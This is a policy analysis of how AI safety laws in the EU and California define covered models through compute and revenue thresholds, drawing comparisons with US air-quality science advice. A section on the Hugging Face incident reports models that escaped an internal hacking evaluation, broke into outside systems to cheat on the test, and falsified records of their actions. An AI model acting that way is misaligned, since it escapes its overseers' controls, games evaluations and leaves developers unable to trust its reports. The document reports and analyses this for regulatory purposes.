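The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common pollutants, which now cover six. In 1977 Congress added an independent committee, now called the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, to review the science behind the limits. It has seven members, including at least one member of the National Academy of Sciences, one physician and one person from a state air-pollution agency. The EPA has usually added a larger panel of specialists for each pollutant, because seven people cannot cover every relevant field.

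| | EU scientific panel | US air committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Individual AI models and ways of evaluating them | Numerical limits on pollutants |
| Members | 60 | 7, usually with added specialists |
| Who appoints them | European Commission | Head of the EPA |
| Timing | When asked, or when a majority suspects a problem | A review at least every five years |
| What officials must do | Decide on an alert within two weeks | Explain any important departure from the committee's advice |

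The duty to explain gives the committee influence even though its advice does not bind the EPA. In 2006 the committee recommended lowering the annual limit on fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 13 or 14. The EPA kept it at 15. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in 2009 because the agency had not adequately explained why 15 was protective enough, and in 2012 the EPA lowered the limit to 12.

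The EU's rules have no equivalent requirement. The AI Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information, but it can close an alert without giving any. The EU panel also does not have to review the 10^25 threshold on a schedule. A regular review would at least force the Commission to defend the current number in public.

The five-year American interval would be far too long for AI. At the growth rate that Epoch AI projects, the compute of the largest training runs would increase about 2,000-fold in that time. The EPA has also been slower than the law allows. Its decisions on the fine-particle limit in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020 all missed the deadline.

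### The fine-particle limit since 2018

Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come mostly from burning fuel. They travel deep into the lungs, and long exposure raises the risk of heart disease, lung disease and early death.

In October 2018, in the middle of a review, the EPA disbanded the panel of about 20 specialists advising the committee on particles. The agency wanted to finish the review by the end of 2020 and left the work to the seven-member committee. In April 2019 the committee told the EPA that it needed more expertise and asked the agency to bring back the specialists or appoint similar ones. The EPA gave the committee a pool of consultants to whom it could send written questions.

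The dismissed specialists met without official status and in October 2019 recommended a limit between 8 and 10. The official committee could not agree on whether to change the limit. EPA staff had concluded that the evidence could reasonably be seen as calling the existing limit of 12 into question. In December 2020 the agency's head, Andrew Wheeler, kept the limit at 12, citing uncertainties in the studies.

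The next administration dismissed the whole committee in March 2021, appointed a new one and restored a specialist panel. In 2022 all members of the new committee agreed that 12 was too high. Most favoured a limit of 8 to 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. The EPA chose 9 in February 2024 and estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. It left the separate daily limit at 35, although most of the committee wanted to lower that too.

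In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the committee again. That November, the EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down its own limit of 9. It argued that the previous administration had tightened the limit without the full review the law requires. In 2009, the same review procedure had forced the agency to justify a weak limit.

The change between 2020 and 2024 happened partly because more studies had found harm at concentrations below 12. But under administrations of both parties, the EPA also replaced the people who judged the evidence, so it is impossible to tell from the committee's change in advice alone how much was due to science.

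### Scientific advice and political choice

Some of the disagreement was about how much harm to allow, which is not a scientific question. Researchers have not found a level of fine particles below which nobody is harmed, so any limit above zero allows some deaths. The law requires the EPA to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Scientists can estimate how many people would die under a limit of 12 and under a limit of 9, but they have no special authority on which margin is adequate.

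American law makes the two questions harder to separate, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits. An official who thinks a stricter limit is too expensive therefore has a reason to argue that the evidence for it is too weak. In 1995, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this habit of presenting policy choices as scientific ones the "science charade".

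The same two questions arise for AI. Panel members can describe the damage a model might do and help estimate its probability, for example by testing how often the model breaks into a network. Elected governments and the officials who answer to them should decide how much expense and delay society should accept to avoid that damage.

EU law divides these roles roughly correctly, since the panel reports a suspicion and the Commission decides whether to designate the model. But if the AI Office closes an alert without giving reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it doubted the evidence or thought the duties too burdensome. Requiring the Office to publish its reasons, with confidential details removed, would make this clear and protect the panel from blame for decisions it did not make.

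The American committee's practice of recommending a range is also worth copying. In 2022, most of its members told the EPA that the science supported a limit between 8 and 10, which left the agency to choose a value. The EU panel could likewise recommend a range for the compute threshold, and tell the Commission how many models each of several values would cover and which capable models each would miss, before the Commission picked one.

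### Industry influence and control over appointments

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, warned the Commission about industry influence before anyone had applied to join the panel. Its letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace-safety agency, who wrote that conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The letter also gave a practical reason for strictness. In a 2024 case about a medicine, the EU's highest court had sided with a company that challenged an expert group's impartiality, and AI providers could bring similar challenges.

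Zenner took the opposite view. The best people in the field often have research grants or testing contracts from AI companies, and Zenner thought this acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. Organisations that test unreleased models need the developers' permission, so the people who know most about those models tend to have agreements with the companies that make them. A complete ban on ties would therefore leave the panel dependent on people who see a model only after its release.

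The regulation's compromise excludes contracts that "could affect" a member's independence, which leaves the Commission to judge each one. It would be safer to let members who work with a company give evidence on an alert about it, but not vote. The regulation already requires the Commission to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks, but has no explicit rule about votes.

Strict independence rules can also be abused. In 2017 the EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, arguing that the money compromised their independence. It did not bar scientists paid by industry. The rule pushed out academic experts, and a federal court struck it down in 2020.

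Judging by the American evidence, control over appointments is at least as great a danger as company money. The EU's rules give some protection against a purge. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the independence or confidentiality rules, but the regulation gives it no general power to replace the panel mid-term, which the EPA did in 2021 and 2025. Replacements normally come from a reserve list of qualified applicants. But the protection lasts only two years, after which the Commission can decline to renew anyone. Longer, staggered terms would make it harder to replace a majority at once.

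The panel's size also helps protect it from company influence. A company would have to win over 30 of the panel's 60 members to block an alert, compared with four of seven to control the American committee. But a small group of specialists who are right about a danger may struggle to get the 31 votes needed for an alert.

### Speed and dependence on company data

Two weeks is fast for a government decision, and much faster than an air-quality review. Delays are more likely earlier, while the panel's part-time members gather evidence and persuade one another. By late November 2026 the panel had held two regular meetings and one special one. The regulation lets it vote by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. This would speed up routine decisions, but members' silence is a weak basis for accusing a company of creating a systemic risk.

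Evidence is harder to get for AI than for air quality. State agencies run most American air monitors and publish the readings, so the EPA, its critics and its dismissed specialists could all work from the same data. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. According to Uuk, The Future Society and other groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including compute figures and test results.

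The panel's right to request documents does not solve this, because the documents come from the company. Independent testing would help more. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the panel can hold a hearing with outside researchers if three members request it. Both work best for models that are public. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders have little to test, and the panel may have no grounds for suspicion until something goes wrong.

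## The threshold of 10^26 operations in the United States

American rules for AI models have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. President Biden introduced the American threshold in an executive order in October 2023, and California adopted it in a state law in 2025. The OpenAI incident that EU officials investigated in October 2026 was also the first serious test of the California law. State officials concluded that OpenAI had not been required to report the incident.

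### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to explain how they protected the model's weights from theft and share the results of their safety tests. These duties were light, since the order did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

The threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, and no known model had reached it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before any company had released a model above the main threshold, as far as outsiders can tell. A month later, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train.

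Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. Such a model can be small and still know a lot about one dangerous subject. Evo 2, a DNA model released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so its training compute was roughly

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

This is 22 times the biological threshold but about a fiftieth of the general one. California's later bills had no separate threshold for biological models.

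The order also required reports on any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of its top speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The government would therefore have known who could train a very large model before anyone trained one.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in California in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and it imposed much heavier duties on developers than Biden's order did. Before training a model, a developer had to have the ability to shut it down completely. The bill also required yearly outside audits.

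The cost condition would have protected small companies, but falling prices would have narrowed the bill's coverage. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the training run would cost $140 million and the bill would apply. If the price halved, the run would cost $70 million and the bill would no longer apply, although the model would be just as capable. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the $100 million cost threshold.

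Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although small specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted a law to consider how people use a model. Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of danger, but his objection was a better argument for adding other tests to the bill than for having no law. A year later he signed a bill that used the same compute threshold.

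### The two tiers of SB 53

Wiener also wrote that bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

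| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
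| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have far more than $500 million in revenue, so any of them that has trained a model above 10^26 operations is a large frontier developer. At first, the compute threshold excluded more companies than the revenue threshold did. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations when the law passed.

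The lower tier is for companies that can pay for a huge training run but sell little, most likely start-ups with rich investors. Revenue is a poor measure of such a company's resources, and it lags behind growth, as average assets did for Silicon Valley Bank. A start-up that had revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

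The definitions also leave a gap for models that two companies train in turn. Suppose one company uses 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company adds 5 × 10^25. The resulting model has taken 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but a frontier developer must itself use more than 10^26, so on a literal reading neither company qualifies. EU law has a similar gap, which the European Commission can fill by designating the model, but SB 53 gives no California official that power.

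Legislators narrowed the bill in response to opponents before passing it. *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped the requirement for independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.

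SB 53 has much lighter duties than SB 1047, and most of them apply only to companies with high revenue. Lighter duties cost less to meet, so cost alone would justify a lower threshold, but political bargaining reduced both the duties and the number of companies subject to them.

SB 53 became a model for laws in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature first passed a bill with thresholds for compute and training cost, then agreed to replace them with California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

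### The annual review of the definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the three definitions every year and recommend changes. The aim is for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of AI development, and for "large frontier developer" to cover well-resourced companies. The California Department of Technology gives the criteria it must consider, which include three practical tests of a definition:

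- whether developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to determine who is covered
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer

The department must also consider the views of researchers, industry and others, as well as thresholds in international standards and federal law. If federal law adopts a definition, the department must follow it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

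No common metric does well on all three practical tests.

| Metric | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Fairly, apart from disputes over what counts | Partly, if a cloud company supplied the chips |
| Last year's revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes audited accounts |
| Spending on advanced AI research | Partly, from budgets | No, because someone must decide which research counts | Rarely |
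| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | No | No | Yes, if the developer gives them access |

Revenue does best in this table, although it is a very poor indicator of whether a model is dangerous. The three tests favour metrics that are easy to administer. The department must also consider whether a definition still describes the frontier, which is also a separate question from whether it catches dangerous models. If the department follows its instructions closely, it will tend to recommend raising the compute threshold as the largest models grow.

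The department stopped taking public comments on June 1, 2026, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official page that tracks the report, showed no filing in August 2026. Unlike the European Commission, the department cannot amend the threshold itself. It can only advise the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change it.

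### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities and broken into systems at Hugging Face. They were trying to get information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but had not told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that hundreds of AI agents took part and that some falsified records of what they had done.

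Under SB 53, developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 requires a report only if an incident involves a model above 10^26 operations and fits the definition of a "critical safety incident", so either threshold could have excluded the hack.

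The definition of a reportable incident was almost certainly the reason. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, an explanation that concerns the type of incident rather than the size of the model. In September, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider expanding the definition to cover the recent incidents at "large frontier developers". The order did not mention the compute threshold and treated the companies as already covered by the law. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, so outsiders cannot completely rule out that it was below 10^26 operations.

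The definition covers four kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | Did the hack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, with harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
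| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind does not require any injury, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion probably does not apply here. The hack began during an evaluation, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking and wanted the models to stay inside the test environment. The models falsified records and got around its controls, which the test was not designed to elicit.

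The requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk is harder to meet. The models caused limited damage and were trying to get test answers. But many scenarios for an AI catastrophe begin with models that escape their developer's controls and hide what they are doing. The state's reading is defensible, but officials could also have decided that OpenAI had to report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, has called the law unclear on this point.

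SB 53 did not clearly require a report from OpenAI, one of the companies legislators most wanted to cover, because its definition of an incident was too narrow. A lower compute threshold would have made no difference unless the models were below 10^26 operations.

This is partly because legislators narrowed the bill in 2025, limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. That choice fits badly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before deciding on stricter rules. Near misses are among the most useful evidence of this kind, but a definition that usually requires an injury excludes most of them.

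Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. This is plausible because the vetoed bill's definition of a safety incident did not require an injury. Developers would have had to report, within 72 hours, any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the bill's examples included a model acting on its own against its user's wishes. A developer could still have disputed whether the hack increased that risk.

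Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack in November and called it "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. A company can therefore face legal action over an incident it had no duty to report. But the state knew about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it, and a lawsuit filed months later does little to replace an early warning.

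### California's review and the bills of December 2026

Newsom's September order gave the Government Operations Agency two months to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main recommendations:

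- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, where SB 53 lets large developers write their own frameworks.
- Independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of incident.
- The state should be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.
- The state should be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

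The summary proposes no new figure for compute or revenue. Its main proposals concern what companies must do and which events they must report.

On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), which would amend SB 53. The bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, according to the commentator Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). Its strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

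| | Compute threshold | Financial threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | In force |
| AB 1 | 10^25 | Frontier AI research spending above $100 million a year, for the strongest duties | Introduced |

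Research spending is a better measure of a company's resources than revenue, because it also identifies start-ups that have raised billions but sold nothing. However, it is harder to verify, and companies would have a reason to label some of their research as something other than frontier AI, so the bill would need to define carefully which spending counts.

AB 1's two figures also work better together than they would separately. At the earlier price of $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million, so nearly every company that trained such a model would also pass the spending threshold that year. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many more companies could afford while spending less than $100 million a year. Those companies would have only the lighter duties.

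AB 1 would lower California's threshold to 10^25, which Anthropic has also proposed. That would cover many more models, since most of those on Epoch AI's list fall between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU already uses 10^25, but experts and some governments urge it to update that threshold because too many models now exceed it. If AB 1 became law and the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, each would have the threshold the other has now.

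AB 1 would also expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the escapes of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days now, and one hour if lives were in immediate danger. Large developers would have to let state-assigned evaluators work inside the company. Every frontier developer would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not just before releasing it.

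Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, uses compute differently, by requiring developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between research, reducing risk and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the amount used for frontier research and require a minimum share for reducing risk, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported. If the office required 10% for risk reduction, a company with 100,000 chips would have to use 10,000 of them for that purpose, and the number would rise automatically as the company added chips.

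A required share adjusts to growth better than a fixed number of operations, but companies can meet it by relabeling their work. For example, research on making a model follow instructions can make the model both safer and more useful. A company that counted all such work as risk reduction could reach 10% without changing what it did. SB 27 requires independent verification of the reports, and the verifiers would have to decide many such cases.

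Congress could block much of this. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

### The case for narrow coverage and the case for broad coverage

Compliance costs are the main reason to cover few companies. If a safety framework and its paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. SB 53's findings give this as a reason to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They add that such companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that California may then need further legislation.

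Broad rules can also protect the leading companies from competition. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California to strengthen it a month after disclosing the hack. It wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI described its own new safeguards as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might not be able to absorb such costs.

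This worry is a good argument for exempting small companies from expensive duties, but a weaker one against the duties themselves. Mowshowitz replies that AB 1 and SB 27 seriously restrict only the leading companies, which would be at a disadvantage. That reply holds for start-ups below the spending threshold, but a company that spends $110 million a year would have the same kinds of duty as OpenAI with a tiny fraction of its budget. A third tier, or duties that grow with spending, would reduce the problem.

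The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends the existing state laws for a different reason in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. It argues mainly for light duties, and this argument would hold even if the laws covered many companies, because disclosure costs little compared with outside testing.

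Legislators who want broader coverage can point out that a company's revenue does not determine what its models can do. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Smaller companies may soon train models as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face, and SB 53 would not apply to them if they used fewer than 10^26 operations. Wiener has also pointed out that people can already download many models, some from foreign developers. No threshold would let California recall copies of those models, but a lower one could bring future developers under the law earlier.

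The best threshold depends on the duty it triggers. State-assigned evaluators are expensive for companies and hard for the state to find, so only the leading developers should have to accept them. The EU already struggles to staff its much smaller oversight unit for models above 10^25 operations. Incident reporting can cover many more companies, because a company whose models cause no incidents has nothing to report.

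A broad reporting duty could still overwhelm officials if it defined incidents too loosely. American export officials had a similar problem in the late 1990s, when few of the computers they reviewed needed a licence. The Office of Emergency Services reasonably resists reports of every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. A definition limited to models that escape their developer's control or enter other organisations' systems without permission would exclude ordinary cybersecurity problems but still cover the Hugging Face hack.

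## Powerful models trained below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in a post that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some took far fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of that year's Claude models were outside the definition. If one of them escaped Anthropic's control, the company would have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

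McCandlish gave no figure for any single model and did not say which ones were below 10^26. The totals include training after pre-training, as forum user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), citing a later clarification. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26 without contradicting the statement. It is unclear from the reports whether the totals include compute used to write synthetic data, which counts under EU law.

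Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest public estimate for any model, as Our World in Data reported. A Claude model just under 10^26 would have used about a ninth as much. This gap between two leading developers is nearly as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds. The comparison is rough because outsiders estimated Astra's compute and Anthropic's most capable model may have used more than 10^26. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, so Epoch's earlier estimate that Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26 may be too high.

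McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face hack unregulated. This is weak evidence that the threshold was responsible, because McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, and California officials said they based their decision on the type of incident.

### Why compute and capability come apart

Better methods let a developer train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this with small models. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, six years of improvement in data had the same effect as using 12 times more compute,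 and the improvement in recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times more. Better data mostly means choosing and cleaning text more carefully, which adds little to the total compute used for training.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link. In this stage, which follows pre-training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the successful attempts. On the day of McCandlish's disclosure, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which shows the effect of this stage using data on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's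 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

EU and Californian law both count compute used for reinforcement learning towards the total, so developers cannot use it to hide compute. But an operation used for reinforcement learning can improve a model's skill at some tasks much more than one used for pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

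A model can also compute for longer when it answers a question, and no existing compute threshold counts this. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress comes from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to computation at the time of use. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to write one token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14. If the model first reasons for 500,000 tokens, it uses about a thousand times as many, or 10^17. Even 10,000 copies reasoning this way about one problem would use only about 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. Adding this compute to the training total would hardly change the total, although it could greatly change what the model achieves, so a law that tried to cover it would need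 a separate threshold.

Distillation gives a small model some of a larger one's ability, and the EU does not count the larger model's training compute toward the small model's total. Someone still has to train the larger model first, so distillation does more to spread an existing ability than to create a new one. That distinction matters less to a regulator who fears misuse, because criminals can use an older model if it is good enough for their purpose.

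Developers can also build on a finished model. Adding 10^24 operations of specialised training to a downloaded model would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, which small companies can afford. The EU's and California's rules both have gaps when one company trains a model and another trains it further.

### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Researchers usually state efficiency gains as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. If that factor is g, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

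10^26 / g^t

operations after t years.

Estimates of g vary widely. Multiplying Patel and Han's two gains gives a 44-fold improvement in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated from published results up to 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. The 95% range was five to 14 months, or between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. The table uses Patel and Han's rate, Ho and colleagues' central estimate and the fast end of their range.

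| Annual gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 2.8-fold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

The lowest rate may be too low for leading models. Patel and Han trained models with a millionth of the compute set by the EU threshold, and many improvements help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves about 10% of training compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Patel and Han also left out reinforcement learning.

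Progress may have become much faster in 2026. OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, and the evaluation group METR analysed it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This cannot go into the table as a value of g, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. The forum user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. If so, part of the jump comes from earlier progress that was released late. Measures of finished models' capabilities have not accelerated as much, which also makes it risky to extrapolate from a few months of loss data.

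*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of publicly released models, provides the best evidence against rapid drift. It found that two teams using the same amount of training compute can produce very different models. But on most tasks, the best performance that developers reliably reached with a given amount of compute stayed stable over time, so newer models have mostly been catching up with what was already possible. Mathematical reasoning was the main exception.

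Regulators need to know whether dangerous skills improve the way mathematical ability does. Hacking probably does, because a computer can check whether an attack worked, just as it can check many mathematical answers, which makes both suitable for reinforcement learning. Skills that need a laboratory to check, such as designing a pathogen, may improve more slowly at a fixed budget. The 2.8-fold rate is a reasonable middle assumption for general ability, but nobody has a good estimate for each dangerous skill.

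### Drift in two directions

The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. A fixed threshold therefore covers more ordinary models each year, while efficient developers can build more capable models below it.

An invented example shows both effects. An ordinary developer uses 10^25 operations this year, increases its compute 4.3-fold a year and keeps using today's methods. An efficient developer stays at 9 × 10^25 operations, just below a threshold of 10^26, but improves its methods 2.8-fold a year. The last column shows how much compute would be needed to train the efficient developer's model with today's methods.

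| Year | Ordinary developer's compute | Above 10^26? | Efficient developer's compute | Above 10^26? | Equivalent with today's methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.0 × 10^25 | No | 9 × 10^25 | No | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.3 × 10^25 | No | 9 × 10^25 | No | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | 9 × 10^25 | No | 7.1 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 8.0 × 10^26 | Yes | 9 × 10^25 | No | 2.0 × 10^27 |

After two years, the law covers the ordinary model and exempts the efficient one, even though the exempt model is equivalent to about four times as much compute. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary model, but it would also let the efficient developer build a stronger model without being covered. Lowering it would cover the efficient model, but also every ordinary model above the new threshold. The example exaggerates the gap, because ordinary developers also adopt published methods. But many of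 the best methods are secret, so the leading companies probably get more from each operation than their competitors.

### The 2024 debate after two years

Heim and Koessler made the strongest case for compute thresholds in 2024, but they defended compute only as a first filter. Their main reasons were that developers know how much compute they will use before training starts, and that using less normally makes a model weaker.

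Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the strongest case against them the same year, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker called the thresholds in use "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of Hooker's examples was that newer models such as Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. By the rule of thumb for training compute, Falcon took

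6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24

operations and the Llama model took

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23

which is about a fifth as many. The Llama model came out seven months after Falcon.

Anthropic's disclosure makes it harder to argue that such cases involve only models well behind the frontier, and that the leading models will still need the most compute. It also weakens the argument that compute is hard to game, because a developer with better methods can stay below a threshold without falling behind.

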